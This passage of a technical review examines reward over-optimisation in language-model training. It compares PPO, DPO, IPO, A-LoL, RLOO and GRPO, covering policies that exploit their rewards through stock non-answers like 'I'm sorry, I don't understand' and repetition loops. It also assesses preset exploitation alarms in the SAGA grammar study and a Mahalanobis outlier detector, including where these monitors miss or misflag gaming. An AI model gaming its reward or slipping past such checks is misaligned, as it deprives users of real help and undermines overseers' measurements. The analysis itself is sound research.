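| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
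|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.446 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.217 | 4.01 | 1.89 | 0.09 |

All three policies are on the proxy's frontier, and a plot of the proxy reward would look normal, with a slope suggesting that tightening the constraint always lowers the reward. Beyond 1.24 nats, however, tightening it raises the true reward. Plotting a held-out reward would show this only if that reward doesn't share the proxy's error and the sample contains the flawed answers. An exploit that the reference model produces once in 100,000 answers will usually be missing from a sample of 1,000.

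Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether average reward is the right quantity to plot. Most reward models learn from comparisons, so people never directly confirm the size of a score. If the scores are stretched without changing their order, best-of-n sampling picks the same answers, but the average reward and the shape of the plot change. Sriraman and Block prefer the win rate against a comparison model, with ties counting as half a win.

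However, a win rate is only reliable if the judge is. Suppose the judge is the same reward that selected the best of $n$ answers from the reference model. If there are no ties, the selected answer beats a fresh answer from that model with probability $n/(n+1)$. For $n = 100$ this is about 99%, even if the reward measures nothing of value.

### Noise, length and few runs

The divergence on the horizontal axis is also an estimate. Each point in Wu and colleagues' plots is an average over 200 prompts for the summaries or 280 for the chatbot. If the log-ratio of a single answer has a standard deviation of 10 nats, an average over 280 answers has a standard error of 0.6 nats, and the difference between two policies' averages has a standard error of 0.85 nats. The gap of 2.2 nats between DPO and P3O would then probably be real, but a gap of 1 nat could easily be noise. The sample can also miss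 rare outputs. If 1% of a policy's answers have a log-ratio of 100 nats, they add 1 nat to its divergence, but a sample of 200 answers has a 13% chance of containing none of them.

Noise also raises the apparent frontier, because some points are on it partly by luck. Among 40 equally good checkpoints whose measured rewards have a standard error of 0.01, the one with the highest measured reward will look about 0.02 better than it is. A method with more runs or more checkpoints therefore has an advantage. In the sentiment experiment this probably worked against DPO, which had four runs, fewer than the versions of PPO combined.

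Answer length affects both reward and KL. A policy that writes shorter answers usually has a lower total KL for the same change per token. In the chatbot experiment, P3O's answers were about a quarter shorter than PPO's, so PPO's total KL was 71% of P3O's even though PPO diverged only about half as much per token. About half of DPO's excess KL over P3O came from longer answers, and the other half came from more divergence per token. A plot of total KL can't separate the effect of length from that of divergence per token, so the average length should appear next to it.

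Length can influence the judge used for the vertical axis. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, its judgments favored longer, more repetitive summaries more than people's did, and DPO won 47% of comparisons with PPO. Asking GPT-4 to consider conciseness as well put DPO ahead, with 54%. With human judges, DPO won 58%.

Most of these curves come from very few runs. The 22 runs in the sentiment experiment are consistent with one run for each setting of DPO, unlikelihood training and three versions of PPO, plus two runs of imitation training. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' safety task, two GRPO runs with the same listed settings gained 2.104 and 1.909. The random seed or an unlisted setting may have caused this difference, which is about six times the gap between the best GRPO run and the best PPO run, so this evidence isn't enough to rank the two methods.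 DPO's lead in the sentiment experiment is less likely to be luck, because it held across the range of divergences and against several versions of PPO, but its size is uncertain without repeated runs.

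## Offline methods and online PPO compared on the same rewards

Online training scores the policy's own text, so a policy that finds a flaw in the reward learns to repeat it. Offline training lacks this feedback, and DPO also lacks a separate reward model, but the experiments mostly indicate that neither difference prevents exploitation. PPO produced the most generic replies in one widely cited comparison, but other online methods did not produce the very short answers that PPO did, and offline policies also got worse with further training. Where experimenters compared policies at equal KL divergence, online training produced better text.

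### Learning only from above-average answers

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, compared PPO and DPO with their own offline method, advantage-leftover lunch RL (A-LoL). It starts from a dataset that pairs each prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, and from a reference model trained to imitate those answers. The reference model answers a few hundred held-back prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and a small network learns to predict the reward $V(x)$ that the reference model would get on any prompt. The advantage of a dataset answer is its reward minus this prediction:

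$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

If the reference model would score about 45 on a prompt, a dataset answer that scores 60 has an advantage of 15, and one that scores 40 has an advantage of −5. A-LoL discards every answer with a negative advantage, about a third of the data in the main experiment. It raises the log-probability of each remaining answer with the weight

$$A(x,y)\;\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},\; 0.1,\; 1.9\right)$$

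The ratio adjusts for the difference between the policy and the reference model, whose distribution the dataset is assumed to follow. Without clipping, the ratio fluctuated so much that training broke down. A-LoL's clipping limits the size of an update but does not stop it. An answer that has become ten times as likely still gets an update weighted by 1.9 times its advantage, whereas PPO stops reinforcing a change once it passes the limit. In plain A-LoL, 89% of the ratios were outside the clipping limits. The A-LoL sequence variant clips each token's ratio separately, and only 24% of those ratios were outside.

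The policy therefore stays near sensible text mainly because of the dataset. Every update makes an answer already in the dataset more likely, so the policy never learns from the reward that a phrase absent from the data would score well.

Another variant drops the ratio and adds a KL penalty, and its formula shows how such a penalty can go wrong offline. Baheti and colleagues write the update as

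$$A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) - \beta\,\nabla \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The reference model is frozen, so its gradient is zero and the expression simplifies to $(A - \beta)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$. The penalty only subtracts a constant from every advantage. Any answer with an advantage below $\beta$ becomes less likely with each update, however far the policy has moved from the reference model. A real KL penalty would grow with that distance. If the code follows the formula, this would explain why the variant lost reward late in training on the assistant task and degenerated on a commonsense-reasoning task.

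### The assistant task

The main experiment fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on conversations in which a user asks for help or tries to elicit something harmful. A-LoL and PPO used scores from a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, while DPO used the human preferences directly. A held-out reward model with 6.5 billion parameters scored the results, but it comes from the same developer as the smaller one and may share its biases. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

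| Source of answers | Held-out reward | Length | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers in the dataset | 50.3 | 46.7 | 0.099 | 0.471 |
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51.1 | 0.067 | 0.246 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 | 0.065 | 0.288 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 | 0.094 | 0.403 |
| A-LoL sequence | 57.6 | 40.1 | 0.105 | 0.464 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 16.9 | 0.123 | 0.381 |

PPO improved mainly on the harmful prompts, where its score rose from 54.8 to 64.0, close to A-LoL's 64.3. On the three sets of requests for help, its score either rose by a few points or fell. This may be because PPO sometimes gave a reply that is harmless on any prompt but useless on most. For example, it answered "I'm sorry, I don't understand" both when asked how to take revenge on an ex-girlfriend and when asked for the best way to break someone's hand. Poor tuning or too little training doesn't obviously explain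 the result, since PPO had adaptive KL control, a choice of four learning rates and 2.6 times as many training steps as the offline methods.

DPO failed in a different way. Its answer to the question about revenge repeats "I'm not a person. I'm a system" until it reaches the 128-token limit. Baheti and colleagues describe its answers as unusually long and less diverse, which is true compared with A-LoL. But DPO's distinct-2 is higher than the reference model's, so an experimenter who watched only for a drop from the starting value would have missed the problem. Every policy chose the most probable token at each step, which probably contributed to the loops, since GPT-2 often loops under that rule even without reward training. But A-LoL used the same rule, so the rule alone doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

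GPT-4 and human raters compared answers from DPO and A-LoL, but not PPO, with the preferred answers in the dataset. GPT-4 rated DPO's answer more helpful than the preferred one in 41.2% of comparisons and A-LoL sequence's in 54.7%, although DPO had a slightly higher held-out reward. The length of DPO's answers may explain the discrepancy if the reward model overrates long answers. GPT-4, by contrast, was instructed that a good response should not contain repetitive details.

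Human raters put the two much closer, at 47.8% and 49.3%. With fewer than 140 comparisons each, the standard errors are about 4 points, so the human ratings don't show that DPO's text was worse. In one safety comparison, DPO's answer to a question about breaking a hand repeated itself at length about wanting to do good things, but both the human raters and GPT-4 judged it safer than the dataset's answer, which suggested a big stick.

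### PPO's stock replies on Reddit

In a second task, a 355-million-parameter chatbot replies to Reddit comments. The reward is the sum of five scores, each between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, the probability of upvotes, and word rarity. The rarity score is an average of word weights, which are high for words uncommon in the training data, and it is reduced for short replies. The figures below are for models trained on upvoted replies.

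| Measure | Reference model | A-LoL sequence | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 2.93 | 3.28 | 3.06 |
| Fluency | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Engagement | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Upvote probability | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Word rarity | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Length | 14.7 | 15.9 | 5.8 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.409 | 0.519 | 0.024 |

PPO's typical replies include "I'm not sure what you mean" and "I don't know what this means". Its distinct-2 of 0.024 corresponds to roughly 230 different word pairs across its replies to the 2,000 test comments, compared with about 11,000 for the reference model. Meanwhile, the rarity score, which Baheti and colleagues included to encourage diversity, rose from 0.26 to 0.43. The score is computed for each reply separately, so repeating a reply across prompts doesn't lower it. To prevent this, a diversity reward would have to compare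 replies to different prompts.

PPO also finished 0.22 points behind A-LoL on the reward it was trained to maximise, even though it could score its own text. One likely reason is that a policy that always gives the same reply always receives the same reward, so it has no differences in reward to learn from. Baheti and colleagues reused the PPO settings from the assistant task, and better settings might have kept the policy exploring for longer. They attribute the failure to rewards that were not designed for online exploration.

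The comparison is strong evidence that this PPO run exploited the reward, but weaker evidence about offline methods in general. It excludes DPO because the data contain no preference pairs, and ILQL, which also learned offline from Reddit comments, collapsed when its values were weighted strongly. The results tables for both tasks also don't report KL divergence, so PPO may have moved further from its reference model than A-LoL did. PPO did not necessarily move very far, though, because a policy that always writes a stock reply can have a low KL divergence.

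### Answer length distorts the other metrics

On the assistant task, PPO produced the most generic answers and had the highest distinct-1. The same thing happened when Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (*Back to Basics*, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on similar conversations. Besides DPO and PPO, they tested REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler online method than PPO. RLOO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. GPT-4 judged the answers against the preferred ones in the dataset.

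| Policy | Tokens per answer | Win rate (%) | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 32.0 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 40.4 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 60.6 | 64.1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 27.6 |
| DPO | 104.4 | 61.9 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 33.8 |

PPO's distinct-1 score is 4.3 times DPO's, but much of this gap in measured diversity comes from answer length. If the scores pool 1,000 answers, DPO's answers contain about 8,400 different tokens and PPO's about 5,600, so DPO used the larger vocabulary. The length adjustment from the first section, with a vocabulary of 32,000, gives 0.44 for PPO and 0.27 for DPO, a ratio of 1.6. This correction is still too small because it assumes that all tokens are equally likely, while in real text a few common tokens appear very often. A fairer comparison would cut both sets of answers to the same total number of tokens.

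Length can also affect perplexity, though less directly. Ahmadian and colleagues computed perplexity on the preferred answers in the test set, so it does not measure the fluency of the policy's own text. A policy that usually stops after one sentence assigns a high probability to ending there. When the human-preferred answer continues, the policy gives the next token a low probability, which raises perplexity. PPO's 40.4 may partly reflect this effect. If perplexity were computed on the policies' own answers instead, short answers would score worse because their unpredictable openings make up more of the text.

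RLOO is an online method like PPO and used the same reward model, yet it produced answers of normal length and had a win rate twice PPO's. On Reddit summaries, PPO and DPO had similar win rates, at 67.6% and 66.6%. PPO's short answers therefore look like a problem with PPO on these conversations rather than a general consequence of scoring the policy's own text. Ahmadian and colleagues did not match DPO and PPO on KL or study over-optimisation.

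Lower diversity would not prove exploitation even if length were equal. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO to summarise Reddit posts, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than a supervised model's, while summaries of different posts were only slightly less diverse than before PPO training. GPT-4 still preferred PPO's summaries to the supervised model's, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had trained on. PPO lost about as much quality as the supervised model in moving to news, and its drop was smaller only on the hardest shift in a separate instruction-following task. A stronger KL penalty reduced the diversity of PPO's outputs further and also lowered their quality.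 Similar summaries of one post may mean only that the policy has settled on a good summary, whereas PPO's Reddit replies were alike across different comments.

### Online and offline training at equal KL

A fair test would change only the source of the text and compare the policies at the same distance from the reference model. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, came close to this. They did not use PPO, which needs the policy's own text and has no natural offline version. Both sides used the IPO loss, which works on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

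$$(\Delta - m)^2, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $m$ is a fixed target for the margin $\Delta$, and a smaller target keeps the policy closer to the reference model. (The paper prints the target as $\beta/2$ but describes a larger $\beta$ as stronger regularisation, which would fit $1/(2\beta)$.)

As in the gold-score experiments, Tang and colleagues treated a large model's preferences as the ground truth. This gold model, which had 11 billion parameters, relabelled four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained the offline policy directly on these labels. For the online policy, they first trained a proxy preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge pairs of answers that the policy had just written. The policies and the proxy each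 had 770 million parameters. To evaluate the policies, the gold model compared each one's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong baseline.

On all four datasets, the win rates of both online and offline policies rose and then fell as KL grew. At equal KL, the online policy generally won more often, and its best win rate was higher on every dataset, most clearly for summaries and helpfulness. The set-up favoured the offline side in one respect, because Tang and colleagues ran online training with one fixed group of settings but pooled offline runs with different learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths. They estimated KL from one answer to each of 256 prompts, so it is somewhat uncertain, but that noise wouldn't explain the lower offline peak win rates.

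The result is surprising because the online policy learned from a proxy that introduced errors beyond any in the labels. The offline policy's lower win rate at equal KL could mean that it exploited its training signal more, or that more of its divergence came from changes that didn't affect quality. The evidence of over-optimisation is the decline in win rate after its peak, which occurs with both kinds of training.

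### Explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training has an advantage because its text is more varied. They saved every judged pair from the online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a fresh policy on them offline. This policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online policy. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so the order matters. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the text only has to come from a fairly recent version of the policy.

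Better answers in the dataset didn't help either. When both answers in every pair came from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, the offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting policy worked better. A policy can apparently learn more from comparisons between answers it might write than between excellent answers it would almost never write.

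Offline training treats the policy as a classifier, where a positive $\Delta$ means the policy has correctly identified the better answer. Proxy preference models classified 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, compared with about 70% at best for the offline policies. Online policies wrote better answers than offline policies, even though they classified the dataset's pairs correctly about half the time or less.

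The reason may be that the loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 15, the margin still grows by 5. Tang and colleagues found that preferred answers became less likely during training under all their methods, with the largest drop in offline training. The lost probability has to go to other text, which an offline loss never evaluates.

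A loss that doesn't use the rejected answer avoids this problem, so they also trained policies to imitate only the better answer of each pair. The gap remained on most datasets, though with this loss the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly but did not close it.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

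A second study from 2024 tested offline methods alone, over a wider range of settings. Rafailov and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the original DPO paper, compared DPO with two similar methods. With $u = \beta\Delta$, the three differ only in their loss:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(u)$ |
| IPO | $(u-1)^2$ |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-u)$ |

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with seven values of $\beta$ for each loss, and GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL grew. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to gold scores under reinforcement learning also described these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. (A quadratic in the square root of KL did about as well, so the exact formula is not special.)

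Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a small $\beta$, which constrains the model only loosely, reached their best quality after the first quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and then declined while KL continued to rise. No pair had appeared twice by then, so repeated training on the same examples cannot be the cause. A developer who runs one full pass over the data and keeps the final model would miss the best one.

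IPO reached lower KL at the same $\beta$ and over-optimised less, with little or no decline in the largest model. This is plausibly because its loss rises again when the margin overshoots the target. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is a $\Delta$ of 10, so the loss pushes a pair with a $\Delta$ of 20 back down. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens, if only slightly. SLiC's loss is flat beyond the target, so it doesn't push the margin back down, and its results resembled DPO's. Of the model sizes tested, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to decline almost at once.

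What an offline policy exploits is less obvious, because it has no separate reward model. DPO's derivation treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as an implicit reward, so an error in the reward for unseen text directly changes the probability of that text. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the data do not determine most of these rewards. Each pair constrains only two answers, while the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so many policies fit the data equally well and some favour bad text. They demonstrated this with a small network that chooses one of three actions at each step. After training on a single preference between two sequences, all three methods gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and both sequences in the pair became less likely.

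The usual training curves would not have shown this over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. For IPO there was a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both. Correcting for length changed the win rates at each KL, but quality still declined. An experimenter therefore has to sample answers from several checkpoints and have someone judge them, just as with PPO. These experiments measured KL carefully and show that offline training over-optimises, but they had no online policy, so they don't show whether it does so more or less than PPO.

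### Refreshing the data during training

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treated the difference between offline and online training as a matter of degree. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used a copy of the model to write the training answers and updated the copy every $s$ training steps. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the copy is never updated, since it then uses only the starting model's answers. They used DPO throughout and GRPO as a second online method, but did not use PPO.

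They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checks the final answer, and for general requests, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores the answers. The right-hand columns give win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests that adjusts for answer length. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | Win rate, GPT-4-1106 (%) | Win rate, GPT-4o (%) |
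|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 55.0 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of the gain on general requests, and updating the copy every ten steps achieved nearly all of it. On mathematics, even an update every 100 steps was enough, with an accuracy of 58.9%. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly outdated text does little harm. It also supports their result with a much stronger model, although the offline data here came from the starting policy, the kind of data that had worked best for them.

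These main results include neither KL nor diversity, so the comparison does not control for how far each policy moved from the reference model. Offline training may have scored lower partly because its policy moved less. It is also unclear from the judges' scores how much of the gain on general requests is real. The judges scored online training above offline training, but they ranked the online methods differently on Arena-Hard, another test of general requests. GPT-4-1106 gave online DPO 62.8 and GRPO 59.1, while GPT-4o gave them 50.4 and 54.3.

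The mathematics results are easier to interpret because the training reward and the test both depend on whether the final answer is correct. A policy therefore has little to exploit apart from reaching a right answer by wrong reasoning. Offline DPO still finished 5 points behind online DPO, so at least part of its disadvantage comes from learning less rather than from a faulty reward.

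## Grammar training for Nordic languages with preset alarm thresholds

In most of the experiments so far, researchers recognised exploitation by examining finished runs. A developer with many runs to check would rather set a rule in advance and let a program apply it. Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAGA* while training small language models to write more grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. Their reward comes from a dependency parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Such parsers exist for many languages that have no human preference data.

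### The reward and the alarms

The main model, GPT-SW3, has 1.3 billion parameters. It generates 8 or 16 continuations from the first four to six tokens of a sentence, and the parser scores them. DPO then trains the model on pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring continuation, leaving out pairs whose scores are too close. The trained model can generate new continuations for another round of training.

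A Danish continuation without a single valid sentence scores −1. Any other continuation scores

$$R = 0.5 + 0.5\,(0.5\,c + 0.3\,d + 0.2\,m)$$

Here $c$ is the share of sentences that parse validly, and $d$ is the average depth of their grammatical trees, divided by five and capped at one. The diversity term $m$ is the moving-average type-token ratio, which is the share of distinct tokens in a sliding 20-token window, averaged over all windows.

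After training, the model continues 200 held-out prompts, and a program checks the text. The gap alarm uses Stanza, a parser trained on other data:

$$\text{gap} = a - (0.6\,c' + 0.4\,d')$$

where $a$ is the share of sentences that the reward parser accepts, and $c'$ and $d'$ are Stanza's values for coverage and depth. A gap above 0.20 triggers the alarm. The variety alarm goes off if the type-token ratio falls more than 0.10 below the untrained model's. (A further alarm responds to repeated four-token sequences.)

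The gap is an acceptance rate minus a quality score, so it can be large even when the parsers agree. If both accept every sentence and the trees have an average depth of 2.5, Stanza's quality score is 0.8 and the gap is 0.20. A policy that writes short, correct sentences could therefore trigger the alarm. The Danish reward also increases with tree depth, so training on it tends to lower the gap.

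The trained models' continuations average 13 words in Danish and 16 in Icelandic, so the variety alarm's window often covers the whole text. The ratio is then much like distinct-1 within a single output, and a policy that gave every prompt the same varied sentence would not trigger the alarm.

### Alarms in the Danish runs

The untrained model's acceptance rate was 69.0%. Each run below leaves out one part of the method, except the last, which replaces the graded reward with accept-or-reject labels.

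| Danish run | Accepted by reward parser (%) | Gap | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, four passes | 99.5 | 0.10 | 19.8 | No |
| No diversity term | 98.5 | 0.22 | 32.5 | Yes |
| No filter on pairs | 95.5 | 0.09 | 32.7 | No |
| No bonus for a valid parse | 77.0 | 0.27 | 12.2 | Yes |
| Accept-or-reject labels | 69.0 | 0.29 | 54.3 | Yes |

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues conclude that the model trained without the diversity term learned to exploit the parser, citing its gap and its higher perplexity. The perplexity is the policy's own on 500 Wikipedia sentences, so it tracks forgetting rather than the fluency of the output. The unflagged run without a pair filter has almost the same perplexity, and a flagged run has the lowest. The remaining evidence is the gap, which exceeded the threshold by 0.02 in a single run.

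In another Danish run without the diversity term, by contrast, the reward parser's acceptance rate fell to 61.0%, and the type-token ratio fell from 0.903 to 0.831, too small a drop to trigger the variety alarm. The gap alarm went off, but this looks like failed training rather than exploitation, because a policy whose sentences fail the reward parser more often than before has probably not raised its reward. The variety alarm went off in the run with accept-or-reject labels, where the ratio fell to 0.66, but so did the gap alarm.

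The researchers also trained three baselines on Danish and evaluated them with a newer version of the parser check, which accepts 80.0% of the untrained model's continuations. DPO triggered the gap alarm at 0.226, even though the reward parser's acceptance rate fell to 73.5% while Stanza's rose from 86.5% to 88.0%. Exploitation should instead raise the reward parser's rate and lower Stanza's. GRPO triggered the alarm at 0.202, but with 200 prompts the acceptance rate alone has a standard error of about 0.023, so another sample could easily have put GRPO below the threshold. sDPO, a version of online DPO that weights each pair by its score, stayed below the threshold at 0.175, as did a larger GPT-SW3 model trained with SAGA, at 0.197.

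A small gap isn't reassuring by itself either. In two Norwegian runs that began with supervised training on web text, the reward parser's acceptance rate fell from 66.5% to about 30%, yet the gaps were only 0.056 and 0.016 because both scores were low. A third run of this kind had a gap of 0.248, but the published table does not flag it.

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues state that they set the thresholds on the untrained models, but they don't give the gap for the untrained Danish or Norwegian model. They also did not test the alarms on runs that people had already judged good or bad, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

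### Why Icelandic needed a different rule

The Icelandic reward parser, Greynir, rejects sentences with case or agreement errors. The Icelandic version of Stanza was trained on prose written between the 10th and 18th centuries, so it gives modern sentences low scores even when they are correct. As a result, the gap was 0.465 for the untrained model and also exceeded 0.20 for every trained model.

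The researchers therefore changed the rule to count an Icelandic run as exploitation if Greynir's acceptance rate rises while Stanza's falls below its rate for the untrained model. The new rule compares each parser with itself, so a constant penalty for modern language cancels out.

| Icelandic run | Greynir (%) | Stanza (%) | Meets the new rule | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.4 | 75.8 | – | – |
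| DPO on clean and corrupted sentences | 59.7 | 76.5 | No | No |
| DPO on the model's own text, unfiltered | 85.6 | 80.8 | No | No |
| GRPO | 74.8 | 74.8 | Yes | Yes |
| sDPO | 82.7 | 71.8 | Yes | Yes |
| SAGA, one pass | 88.7 | 80.3 | No | No |
| SAGA, one pass with an added penalty | 85.1 | 75.3 | Yes | No |
| SAGA, two passes | 85.4 | 72.0 | Yes | No |

(The added penalty applies when the preferred continuation becomes less likely than it was under the untrained model. The column on flags refers to the new rule.)

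The DPO baseline trained on clean and artificially corrupted sentences lowered Greynir's acceptance rate by 10.7 points, so it failed to learn the reward. The baseline trained on the model's own continuations without a filter did about as well as SAGA on both parsers, which weakens the paper's claim that only SAGA improves both scores. Of the three DPO variants, only sDPO met the rule for exploitation.

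The rule also has no margin for noise. Stanza's rates come from 400 prompts, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 3 points if the samples are independent. Stanza's rate fell by 1.0 point with GRPO and by 4.0 points with sDPO. If a run raised Greynir's rate and left Stanza's true rate unchanged, the rule would flag it about half the time.

Two SAGA runs in the table meet the rule but are not flagged, and the same is true of two more in a separate comparison of filter settings. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues acknowledge that they used Stanza's rate to choose the filter setting and the number of passes. They therefore picked their main Icelandic run partly by the figure that the alarm checks, which makes the absence of an alarm weaker evidence. That run gained 4.5 points on Stanza, while the average gain over three runs was 3.3.

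They flagged one more Icelandic run, that of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model, for a different reason. They considered its gap of 0.563 too far above the other models' gaps to be explained by the age of Stanza's training text.

The variety alarm is hard to assess here because the paper gives no type-token ratios for the corrupted-sentence DPO, GRPO or sDPO runs in the table. In a separate test, smaller versions of the models summarised Wikipedia articles, a task they had not trained on. The plain DPO model's ratio was 0.113, or two to three different tokens in each window of 20, compared with 0.776 for the untrained model. An alarm that checks only sentence continuations could miss this kind of collapse.

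### Native speakers did not judge the flagged runs

Native speakers compared continuations from SAGA and from the untrained model without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred SAGA in 80% of judgements for Icelandic and 69% for Danish. The preference held when SAGA's text was no longer than the untrained model's (77% and 76%), so length probably doesn't explain it. Norwegian speakers had no clear preference (52%), but they judged a different model from the one in the main results.

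For Danish and Icelandic, the speakers agreed with the alarms in runs where no alarm went off. They saw no output from a flagged run, so we don't know whether they would have agreed when an alarm did go off. A blind comparison between the Danish run without the diversity term and the full method would have tested this directly.

In Icelandic, Greynir's acceptance rate rose by 18.3 points, but speakers' ratings of grammaticality rose by only 0.01 on a five-point scale, while their ratings of fluency rose by 0.51. Speakers preferred the new text, but apparently not for its grammar. The Icelandic model also got worse at reading comprehension, which neither alarm measures. Its exact answers fell from 24.5% to 14.3%, while its perplexity on Wikipedia rose only from 17.0 to 19.5.

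### Outliers inside a reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for exploitation in the reward model's internal representation, so they need no second evaluator. Their reward model reduces each response to a list of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from that list alone. Training makes the list predict human preferences but also penalises it for carrying information about the response. This method, called an information bottleneck, is meant to discard features that don't matter to people.

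The detector measures how far a response's list $s$ lies from those of the reference model's responses, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

$D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary responses hardly vary. If the reference lists follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in a list. With 128 numbers, $D^2$ averages 128, and 1% of reference responses exceed about 168. A response that is 1.15 standard deviations from the mean in each of 128 independent directions also exceeds 168, although no single deviation looks unusual.

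The detector marks a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of reference responses would be that far away. Its overall score is the share of the policy's responses it marks as outliers. With a standard reward model, this share stayed low early in training and later rose sharply.

To check whether outliers were cases of exploitation, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label the responses. They prompted it to mark responses that severely repeat themselves, refuse a harmless request out of excessive caution, or stray far from the question. The labels identify these kinds of bad text, whatever their cause, but miss fluent wrong answers. They also depend on one judge, and judges can differ a lot. On the same 25 Icelandic pairs from SAGA, Claude Fable 5 preferred the trained model in 83% of non-tied cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54%.

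The labelled responses lay clearly further out in plots covering four models and fifteen datasets. This is broad evidence, but the plots don't give a detection accuracy. The accuracies in the paper's tables, such as 68.7% against 64.9% for a standard reward model on one benchmark, measure how often the reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

The 1% threshold is a statistical convention, and it implies a false-alarm rate of 1% on the reference model's own responses. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers remove extreme reference responses to make the distribution closer to normal. This shrinks the estimated spread, so a larger share of ordinary responses crosses the threshold. The detector may also flag good responses that the reference model would not have written. How often this happens is unknown, and it matters more because a policy also moves away from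 its starting point when it improves.

The method can't simply be added to an existing reward model either. When Miao and colleagues tried it with a standard reward model, the outliers did not reliably match the labelled responses.

### Training on the detector's own score

A developer can use a detector to decide when to stop training, or subtract its score from the reward. Miao and colleagues tried both. With GPT-4 as the judge, a policy trained on a standard reward model did better when they stopped training as the share of outliers rose, and it then came out ahead of a policy trained with a KL penalty. They also trained on $r(x) - \gamma D(x)$, where $D(x)$ is the detector's score, and recommended $\gamma = 0.1$.

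They justify the penalty with an argument about uncertainty. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, and preference data have narrowed the weights to a region. Under some further assumptions about the data, the largest possible overestimate of the reward is then proportional to $D$, so subtracting it gives a cautious estimate. This protects against errors caused by having little data on unusual responses, but it would not correct a bias present throughout the data, such as raters' preference for long answers.

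With Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy with the distance penalty in 39.2% of comparisons on harmful prompts and the policy without it in 16.3%, with the rest tied. On requests for help, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%. The penalised policies also had few outliers, but this is weak evidence that exploitation had stopped, because training directly reduced the distance.

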